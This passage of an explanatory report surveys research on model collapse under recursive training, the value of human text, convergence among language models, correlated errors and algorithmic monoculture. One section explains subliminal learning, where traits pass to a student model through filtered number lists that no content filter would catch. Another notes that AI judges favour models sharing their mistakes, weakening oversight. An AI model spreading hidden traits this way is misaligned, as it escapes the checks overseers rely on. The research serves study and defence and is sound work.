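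The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This comes out slightly too low, because the sample's mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. With n texts, the expected estimate is (n − 1)/n times the true variance, or 99% of it for 100 texts. Each generation takes 99% of what the previous one left, so after t generations

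expected variance = 0.99ᵗ × original variance

and after 100 generations about 37% remains. With 1,000 texts per generation, 90% would remain.

The average understates how much variance most chains lose, because a few chains stay wide by luck and pull it up. Half of all chains end with less than about 13% of the original variance.

Correcting the bias in the variance estimate does not prevent collapse. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 keeps the expected variance constant, but *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with certainty. This happens because chance changes multiply. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance, so the variance in a typical chain shrinks even when the average across chains does not. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*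 (2025) treats the process as a random walk of the model's parameters, which biased estimates make worse.

The mean also drifts. If many separate chains start from the same distribution of human texts and use the maximum-likelihood estimate, then after 100 generations each chain has lost on average 63% of its variance, but the chains' means have moved far enough apart that their pooled outputs are on average as varied as the human originals. Someone who surveyed only the pooled text could therefore miss the loss within each chain.

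Words and phrases can disappear in the same way. A phrase that occurs once in a training set has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of equal size, however large the set is. Adding more data therefore helps preserve common phrases much more than the rarest ones.

### Replacing human text and keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the improbable cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that barely resembles the original and often has much less variety. Limited samples are the main cause, but a model's inability to represent the data exactly may also contribute, as may a training procedure that favours some solutions over others. This last cause is closest to the prior in the convergence theorem.

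They tested the process on OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, using the wikitext2 collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. They then trained the next generation of the model on this generated text, which was the same size as the original.

Later generations produced more of the text that the first model rated as probable, along with some text that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original human text into every generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. The models given human text also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect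 of the human text.

The generation method may have added to the loss. The researchers used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so their model behaved more like a learner that chooses the most likely hypothesis than one that samples. Penalising repetition did not help, and it doubled the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict real text.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected to the assumption that new data replace old, because the web keeps most of its old pages when new ones appear. The researchers trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation of models then wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it.

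The models' error on the original stories rose with each generation when machine-made stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. The accumulating models also had more data, so the researchers ran a control in which each generation trained on an equally large set of purely machine-made stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

The mathematics explains why keeping the old data makes such a difference. Consider a model that fits a straight-line relation between inputs and outputs. Every generation's data consist of the previous model's predictions plus new random noise. Let c be the expected squared error of the first model, which learned from real data. With replacement, each generation adds another c, and the error after n generations is

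c × n

With accumulation, the noise in the nth batch affects only one nth of the training data. Its effect on the fitted line shrinks to 1/n, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/n². The total is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c.

In the control with large machine-made sets, more data averages out the noise, so the nth generation adds c/n to the error. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but has no limit, so more data alone slows the damage without stopping it.

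| Error, as a multiple of the first model's | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine data replace everything | 10 | 100 |
| Machine data replace everything, in ever larger sets | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Machine data join the original data | 1.55 | 1.63 |

By the hundredth generation, the real data make up 1% of the accumulated set and the error is still bounded. This process doesn't correct errors that have already occurred, but later errors get smaller. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the related point that accumulation can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data.

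Two details limit what these experiments show about human culture. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data were machine-made from the start. The experiment shows that models can preserve a body of text if they keep training on it, whoever wrote it. In a similar test with photographs of faces, error grew slowly and accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but it lost some less common features, such as glasses and accessories.

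### One word for eight problems

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it. Some define it as a rise in average error, which may be catastrophic, of any size, or without limit. Others concern the shape of the data, such as vanishing variance, the loss of rare cases, the merging or loss of distinct groups, and the appearance of things absent from the original data. The last is a change in how much a model gains from more data.

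Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face-image generator on a growing mixture of real and generated faces. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

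Even a single paper can use "model collapse" in several senses. Schaeffer and colleagues show that in the bell-curve theorem of Shumailov and colleagues, the distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean drifts, and the loss of the tails contributes nothing to that growth. In an early version of the same paper's OPT-125M experiment, the error on real text rose, then fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so the later models were worse but their error did not keep growing.

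They themselves predict that average error will not rise catastrophically, since developers keep old data and improve their filters, but that models will lose some rare material. How much and how quickly is unknown. They also calculate how long a model trained only on its own output would take to reach the point of producing a single outcome. This time is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of variety, and comes to trillions of generations for web-sized data. Total collapse is therefore a remote prospect, but many rare phrases could vanish in the first few generations.

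Other researchers are more pessimistic. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. It also cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. Much of this is compatible with a bounded error, because a model can be permanently worse than one trained on human text without continuing to get worse. Claims of near-certain collapse fit better when machine-made data replace all other data, which is the case least like the web.

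Average error is the wrong measure for a study of culture. A model could lose a dialect and still predict ordinary prose as well as before, and its average error would barely change because the dialect made up so little of the test.

### Fresh human text that nobody has labelled

People still write new pages, but developers cannot reliably separate them from machine-written ones. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this case for bell curves. Each new batch mixes human data with output from the current model, without labels, and the next model fits all the data collected so far.

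They found that the fitted curve returns to the human one if and only if a certain sum grows without limit as batches are added. Each batch's term in the sum is the human share of that batch multiplied by the batch's share of all the data so far.

With equal batches, the tth batch makes up roughly 1/t of the data. If 1% of every batch is human, the sum is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the model eventually recovers completely. It also recovers completely if the human share shrinks towards zero slowly enough. If the share falls in proportion to 1/t, the sum is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which has a finite limit, so some error remains permanently. The remaining expected squared error in the mean is then at most twice that of the first model.

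As long as machines produce less than half of each batch, the estimate of the mean improves about as fast as it would with human data alone. Above half, it still improves, but more slowly. In this model, halving the squared error normally takes about twice as much data, but about 32 times as much when machines produce 90% of each batch. Turgeman and Tirer conclude that detecting machine text is still worthwhile, and their experiments with an image generator agreed with the theory.

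Wu and colleagues extend the question to many models that train on one another. They draw an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it, then look for paths back to a stable source, such as human data or a model that no longer changes. A model that trains only on itself has no such path and collapses. A model that learns from it also collapses, even if it learns directly from a stable source as well. A model can train entirely on other models' output without collapsing if all of those models lead back to stable sources.

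A developer who buys data or distils a competitor's model therefore depends on how the supplier or competitor trained its model. In this work, "collapse" again means an error well above what the same amount of natural data would give. All the models are also trained to learn a single fixed population, but human writing changes, and no single distribution describes all the people who produce it.

### Which parts of a language disappear

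*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* tracked the text that two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, produced over ten generations of self-training, because bell curves cannot show which sentences will disappear. The first generation was trained on 50,000 passages of mostly human-written text, and each generation then produced 50,000 passages to train the next.

Every generation started from the same base model, and only text passed from one generation to the next, so changes could not come from damage building up in the weights. The experiment also closely resembles a transmission chain, where every learner starts with the same prior. But each learner had already trained on a vast amount of human writing, and a chain without such restarts could behave differently.

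The main measure was compositionality, defined here as the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. For example, two sentences about different people giving different things have similar meanings, and their structures are also similar if both name the giver first and the recipient last. LLaMA-2's score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Three collections of human writing averaged 0.43. The researchers had predicted both the rise and the fall. They expected repeated learning to make the language more regular at first, but without a need to communicate, they expected it to then degenerate, as the artificial languages in Kirby's experiments did.

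A simpler explanation for the rise is that the first generations cleaned up irregularities in natural text. To test this, the researchers started other chains from artificial passages with completely regular grammar. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The researchers conclude that this rules out the simpler explanation, but a rise of 0.02 is weak support for that. The fall is much clearer, and the two kinds of chain ended with almost the same score despite their different starts.

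The researchers also compared three ways of selecting text for the next generation. Keeping everything gave a final score of 0.31, and keeping a random 70% gave 0.33. In the third condition, a larger model rated each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary kept its meaning. Keeping the top-rated 70% gave 0.48. The improvement therefore came from how the text was chosen rather than from discarding some of it, and the model that chose it was trained on human text.

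| Measure | Human writing | Start | Generation 10, no filter | Generation 10, quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Regular word forms in English | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Even the filtered text moved away from human writing, becoming more systematic and using more regular verb forms than the human collections. A filter that rewards clarity does not favor "wrung" over "wringed", because both are equally clear. Without a filter, rare irregular verbs such as "wring" became regular by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Text in German and Turkish also became more regular.

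Sentence patterns disappeared in a similar order. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and sentences of the form "It was John who left", were lost first. They lasted about four generations on average, while basic grammatical patterns lasted almost nine.

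Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, so a modern model might preserve more. The study measured constructions and compositionality only in English. The order in which forms are lost probably generalizes better than the speed, since any learner sees fewer examples of rare forms. The chains also received no new human text, so their losses are the ones filtering would have to offset if no human text were added.

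Other filters select text by its origin. Xie and Hu list proposals to watermark machine text so that developers can recognise and remove it. This keeps the human share high, but it also discards useful machine text, and it works only on text from models whose developers add watermarks. Quality filters do not keep the human share high, because good machine-written text passes them easily.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

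Either kind of filter works only if somebody can find the unwanted material in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case where there was none to find. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a student on the remaining answers. The student had started as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about owls. After training, it named owls far more often when asked for its favourite animal. The effect, which they called subliminal learning, also occurred with computer code and written reasoning.

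Their explanation depends on a shared starting point. Suppose the teacher differs from the student by a small change d in its weights. On any input, the difference between their outputs is roughly J × d, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. To reduce that difference, training moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this direction and d is

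dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is never negative. So a small training step on any data, including numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's change or sideways to it, but not away. A student with unrelated weights has no such guarantee, because the same change d would mean something else in its network. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the argument covers a single step from the common starting point, and that nothing in it ensures the same alignment later in training.

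In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing a teacher model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction. This shift also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student model trained on those numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the liking for cats. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote, the student acquired almost no preference for cats. Another model represents cats by a different direction, so training on the same numbers does not give it the same preference.

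The effect is easy to disrupt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, and only for some sizes of add-on. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

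Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, contradict part of this. They produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M, and varied how closely the teacher and student were related. The table gives the share of students that came to favour the target animal more than any comparison student did, and the median gain in the animal's probability among those students.

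| Teacher and student (Pythia-160M unless stated) | Students above every comparison | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point therefore helps greatly but is not strictly necessary. Part of the signal was also less hidden than it had seemed, because it lay in how often each number occurred. The researchers took number lists from an unbiased model and replaced numbers in them with random ones, matching the frequencies in the biased teacher's lists. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia and 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models. A filter that compared number frequencies might catch some of this signal, but one that searched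 for mentions of owls would not.

Subliminal learning fits the definition of culture used here, since the student acquires information that affects its behaviour from another model's products. It is unusual for cultural transmission because the variant that spreads never appears in the text, so no reader can prefer or reject it. It passes most easily between closely related models. Xie and Hu distinguish it from model collapse because it can occur in a single round and need not make the student worse. Whether such traits survive many rounds is an open question.

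### A toy model of the human share

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It adds human text to the copying formula fitted to the German wikis. Suppose that people use form A 80% of the time, and that machines have a mild preference for form B. The floors μA and μB, the probabilities that a machine writes A or B when it sees only the other form, are 0.05 and 0.15. In each generation, a share α of the text comes from people and the rest from machines that have learned from the previous generation. If x is the current share of A, the next is

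x' = αh + (1 − α)(μA + (1 − μA − μB)x)

where h is the human share of A, here 0.8. Setting x' equal to x gives the resting point:

x* = (αh + (1 − α)μA) / (1 − (1 − α)(1 − μA − μB))

| Human share of the text (α) | Resting share of form A | Part of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.28 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.45 | 36% |
| 30% | 0.63 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 83% |
| 100% | 0.80 | 100% |

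Keeping 10% human text (α = 0.1) closes more than a third of the gap between human usage and the usage machines would settle on by themselves. The effect is this large because machines mostly repeat what they see. Copying accounts for 72% of each new generation and doesn't shift usage in either direction. The machines' own preference accounts for 18% and human text for 10%, so human text supplies 10/28 of the total pull. The same amount of human text would have less effect on a form for which the machines had a stronger preference.

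In the toy model, a constant supply of human text does not bring the machines all the way to 0.8, although Turgeman and Tirer proved that any constant share is enough for full recovery. Their models make random errors and have no lasting preference, so the errors average out with enough data. The machines in the toy model prefer B, which pushes them in the same direction every generation. A proof that models will not collapse therefore does not show that they will keep writing as people do.

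Human text also supplies forms that machines would never produce unprompted. If μA were zero, A would die out without human text, but with 10% human text it would settle at 0.34. This may be the most valuable effect of keeping human text, since a rare irregular verb or an unusual construction can return after machines have stopped using it, as long as people still write it and the filters don't remove it.

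An anchor works only for subjects people have written about. Human text contains many ways to say that a search found nothing, and these compete with an agent's "clean null". But it contains no established alternatives to a name that agents give to a tool only they use, so α is effectively zero for that name, even if most of the training data are human.

The single number h also does not capture differences among people. A model that matched the average could lose the usage of every group, just as the long chains moved two communities to the same 60%. To keep each group's usage, the model would need text from each group, labelled or recognisable as that group's, and would have to learn when to write like which group.

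The model also assumes that human usage stays at 0.8. If people instead read machine text and gradually adopt its forms, h moves towards x. If nothing else influences human usage, both shares settle at 0.25, the machines' own equilibrium, for any α below 100%. A larger share of human text delays this but does not prevent it. An archive of older text cannot drift, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading developers have already collected one. But an archive from before 2023 contains none of the words people have coined since.

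## Why shared data and infrastructure make machines alike

Human text keeps machines close to human usage and also makes them similar to one another. Developers draw much of it from the same public sources, so models that have never exchanged a message start with many of the same words, examples and preferences. Shared infrastructure, such as a search engine or a store of skills, adds to the similarity by giving the same material to agents that run on different models.

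### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users, repeating each question 50 times per model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. Among the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

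For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. But those pairs mostly answered different questions, and any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that. In a stricter comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paired answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues treat as strong convergence. Jiang and colleagues' same-question pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the random pairs suggested.

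Neither paper includes human answers to the same questions. In the most famous example, a request for a metaphor about time, 90% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues relabelled used a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so without human answers we can't tell whether the models' answers to this question are more alike than people's.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different developers. In one test, which asks for unusual uses of objects such as a fork, the average distance was 0.738 between two people's answers and 0.459 between two models' answers. Each model on its own scored about as high for originality as a person did, so the models' narrower range appeared only when the researchers compared them with one another.

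The largest recent measurement, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), uses one-word answers instead of embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models, including releases from autumn 2026, to name one member of each of 95 categories and, in a 96th prompt, to "pick a word". Each model answered eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer 95% of those for tools. In 28 of the 96 cases, a single answer took at least 80% of the total. When told to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that didn't give the most common answer usually agreed on the second most common. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

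### Shared mistakes

Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence that two models are alike, because accurate models will agree anyway. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. On a leaderboard with 349 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%. On another, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

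Even independent models would agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The differences between pairs of models are therefore more informative. Agreement was higher when the models came from the same company, had the same architecture (network design) or were both accurate. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

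Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and spread their errors evenly, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 65%, of the questions. If they in fact agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. (The full measure uses the probabilities that models give to each option.)

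Goel and colleagues found that κ rose with accuracy across 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the rise. The rise was steeper among models that had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. κ still treats all wrong options as equally tempting, so a wrong answer that tempts many models can raise it.

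### Close to one another, far from people

Parikh reports that 31% of people in an older American survey named oak before any other tree. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| | Oak | Maple | Other trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Model 2 | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| People | 31% | 25% | 44% |

One way to measure the distance between two rows is to take half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the smallest share of answers that would have to change for one row to match the other. The two models are 4 points apart, and they are 66 and 62 points from people. All three rows have the same favourite, so the models are far from people here because their answers vary less.

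Models and people also have different favourites in other categories. Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer as its one vote in the 14 categories with full human data. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's, and the two groups had the same top answer in only five categories. Most of the American students surveyed named the United States as a country, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. Yet 92% of the models' votes went to answers that at least one person also gave. The tasks don't match exactly, because the survey asked people to list as many examples as they could.

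Artificial agents can closely resemble one another without being unusually different from any one person. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026), a paper by two members of the company Glasp, compared the sentences 18 models picked from web pages with those people had highlighted for their own purposes. On a typical page, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 each picked 14 of 70 sentences and had 8.7 in common, while two readers had 4.1 in common. After allowing for sentence position and length, the overlap beyond chance was 2.8 sentences for the two models and 0.6 for the readers. Those two models were unusually close, and a typical pair of models shared about 1.3 sentences beyond chance.

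The best models agreed with readers as much as another reader did, and no model agreed detectably more. Part of the gap also came from the procedure, because the models gave their top choices while the researchers drew the readers' sentences at random from everything the readers had marked. Choosing sentences the same way for models and readers halved the gap for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.

### Common text and common ancestors

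If a similarity between models comes from human text, it should already be present before developers apply any later training. Parikh examined base models, which have only been pre-trained. When given about six likely answers per category, the base models ranked the most common answer among the 105 models first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

The models share a tendency to pick the typical example, which people also have to a lesser degree. Word frequency alone does not explain their choices. "Serendipity" is rarer in ordinary text than nearly all the other words they picked, and "potato", which is more common in text than "carrot", made up 4 of the 828 vegetables they named.

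Tests on base models can't show how much of this comes from people, because the models tested are recent enough that their web text includes machine writing. Separating human from machine influence would require comparing models trained only on text from before chatbots with otherwise identical models trained on newer text.

A common ancestor is easier to test for, because some developers publish which model they built on. Tülu 3, for example, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. Ancestry explains some particular habits, but unrelated models are already so alike that it can add little to the overall similarity. Kim and colleagues found that a common company raised agreement on errors by 7 percentage points and a common architecture by 8, from a base of about 40%, though models can share an architecture without sharing any weights. Wenger and Kenett found almost the same average distance among five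 Llama models (0.441) as among unrelated ones (0.445). Parikh did find a family resemblance in rare answers, where the closest match for 56 of 93 models was a related model, compared with about 43 expected.

### Later training and borrowed text

When developers release a copy of their model after each stage of training, researchers can see when a similarity appears. In OLMo 3.1 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, the share of answers that matched the favourite of Parikh's panel rose from 23% to 54% when the model first trained on example answers, then to only 57% over the remaining stages. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all.

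In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether such examples create a preference or bring out an existing one. They trained a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and a few dozen metaphors. When they added a single metaphor that the model already favoured, its share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When they added one comparing time to a sandwich, the model kept writing about rivers. The model started using the sandwich metaphor only after they included five to seven copies of it.

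Models trained with similar methods can still differ if their training data differ. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 that went through the same stages of post-training with different data, and found that the two versions lost different amounts of output diversity.

Machine text that passes between developers is the hardest source of similarity to isolate. Jiang and colleagues mention it, along with shared data suppliers, as a possible reason for the similarity they found, but they tested neither. Two models may both prefer a river metaphor because one learned from the other or because both learned from people. An arbitrary marker would be better evidence, as R4 was on the German wikis. A developer could plant a meaningless phrase in one model's output and look for it in later models from other companies. It could also train two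 copies of a model, one with a competitor's text and one without.

"Serendipity" comes close to being such a marker. The OLMo 3.1 base model never picked it in 199 attempts, but the model picked it 14% of the time after training on examples. Some of those examples contained a simulated random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This is suggestive, but the word appears in fewer than 400 of the 2.15 million examples, and nobody has retrained the model without them to see whether the preference goes away.

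### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's ideal forms. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it, text, images and sounds all reflect one underlying reality, and models become more alike as they get better at capturing its structure. On this view, models would converge even if they had no data in common.

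The evidence comes from representations, the patterns of activity inside a model. A common test is to take an item, such as a picture of a cat, list the ten items that each of two models places closest to it, and count how many appear on both lists. Huh and colleagues found more overlap between more capable models, even when one model handled images and the other text.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores by chance. They corrected for this by shuffling the data and measuring how much similarity was left. After this correction, agreement on the overall layout of the data largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours, though not on how far apart those neighbours were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction, which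 works on the best match among all pairs of layers, can itself remove real agreement. They conclude that the question of overall convergence is still open.

Other objections concern what causes the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that networks with random weights were more alike internally than trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from the networks' design. Among trained models, the similarity was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on the statistics of their data but argues that this would not reveal a single reality behind those statistics.

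The hypothesis explains agreement about facts better than agreement about arbitrary choices. No fact about the world makes "serendipity" the right word to pick or mustard the right condiment to name second. Two models could represent oaks and maples in the same way and still name different trees when asked to pick one.

Shared data and infrastructure should make newer models more alike, but measurements of this conflict. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used embeddings to measure diversity and found that it declined over three years of releases. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, also found convergence when they used embeddings, with the distance between five families of models falling by 10% from 2024 to 2026. But when they matched the content of individual sentences, the distance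 grew by 10%, and the way the models ended their answers diverged much more.

In the highlighting study, two models from 2026 agreed with each other about three times as much beyond chance as two from 2024 did, which suggests convergence. In Parikh's census, several companies' models became more conventional over time, but Claude's fifth generation partly reversed this, and there was no overall trend once small and large models were separated. Qiu and colleagues report that individual models are repeating themselves more, which can easily look like convergence between models.

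### Infrastructure as a channel

A search tool can affect agents from every developer at once, since they all read whatever it ranks first, whereas a developer's training data affect its own models. Suppose a store holds 100 equally good skills, and 60% of agents install the one at the top while the rest choose at random. The top skill ends up with just over 60% of all installations. If the store ranks skills by popularity, that skill stays at the top, and its lead looks like proof of quality. A list ordered by date, like the feed on the German wikis, has a milder effect because newer entries keep replacing the early winners.

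People and machines pick up conventions from each other through code repositories. For example, many programmers who need an arbitrary starting number for a random process use 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined entries to programming contests from 2019 to mid-2026 and found growing convergence on 42, as one would expect if models reinforced the habit. The wording of the code also became more alike, but the approaches to the problems did not, so a count of 42s alone would overstate how uniform the entries had become.

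Default settings matter because few users change them. Parikh scored each model's answers by how rare they were among the other models. For the 25 models that let users turn off step-by-step reasoning, answers given under the default settings were about one and a half times as common among the other models as answers given with reasoning off. Some of what looks like a model's character therefore comes from a setting chosen by whoever serves it. Not every layer between model and user has such an effect. Nakayashiki and Watanabe ran GPT-4o both directly and through an intermediary, and the choices it made agreed as closely as those from two direct runs.

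An agent protocol, a common format for messages between agents and tools, can also affect which information agents pass on. If it has a field for results but none for doubts, every agent that uses it will pass on conclusions more reliably than caveats. Access rules determine how far a variant can spread. A private memory confines it to one team, while a public store exposes it to everyone, including people who want to plant content. Deleting an entry from a shared memory service removes it for all the agents that rely on the service, but doesn't remove copies they have already made in their own notes.

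Models that grade other models are infrastructure too. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher grades to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Developers who use the same judge to choose training data or rank their models may therefore be selecting for similarity to that judge.

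Updating a model changes usage fastest. DeepSeek built its V3.2 model on the same base as an earlier version, yet Parikh found that the two had different favourite answers in 40 of 96 categories. If 70% of a population runs on one model, which writes form A 95% of the time, and the other 30% writes it 40% of the time, form A has a share of 79%. An update that cuts the first model's rate to 5% would immediately reduce that share to 16%. Copying, as on the wikis, changes usage far more gradually.

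However, an update doesn't change the memory files and skill descriptions the old model left behind. The new model reads them, and if it copies the forms it finds there, some old habits will return. Whether a convention survives an update therefore depends on how much of it was in these records rather than in the weights.

### Algorithmic monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives.

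In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm's own staff rank the candidates correctly 80% of the time and otherwise put the best one last. An algorithm makes this mistake only 6% of the time, but if both firms use it, they both make the mistake at the same time.

| | Average value to firm 1 | Average value to firm 2 |
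|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 7.30 | 7.30 |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 7.79 | 7.09 |
| Both use the algorithm | 7.20 | 7.20 |

Each firm gains by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, but when both adopt it, both end up worse off than before. Both firms overlook the best candidate 6% of the time with the shared algorithm, compared with 4% (0.2 × 0.2) with separate staff.

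The loss in this example is small, and it would disappear if the algorithm were slightly better. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that the harm to overall welfare does not seem serious in the hiring market it models, though it leaves open whether the same holds in other models.

An average can hide harm that falls repeatedly on the same people. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rank real résumés and assumed that every firm interviews the top quarter of its ranking. If all firms use one model, 75% of applicants never get an interview, however many firms there are. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants still got none, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Every firm was hiring for the same job, so some of those applicants may have been unsuited to it.

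### What likeness is good for

Agents that share associations understand each other with less explanation. For instance, copies of recent models usually agreed on a name for an unfamiliar concept, and an agent can take over another agent's notes more easily if both use words in the same way. Similarity also makes faults easier to correct. A repair to a common library or model reaches every agent that uses it, whereas twenty different faults need twenty repairs. A bad repair does more harm for the same reason, and a fault that every model shares may go unnoticed because no agent disagrees.

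The obvious remedy is to mix models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 votes, and even an endless supply of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of these shared errors may be shared departures from human judgement on ambiguous sentences.

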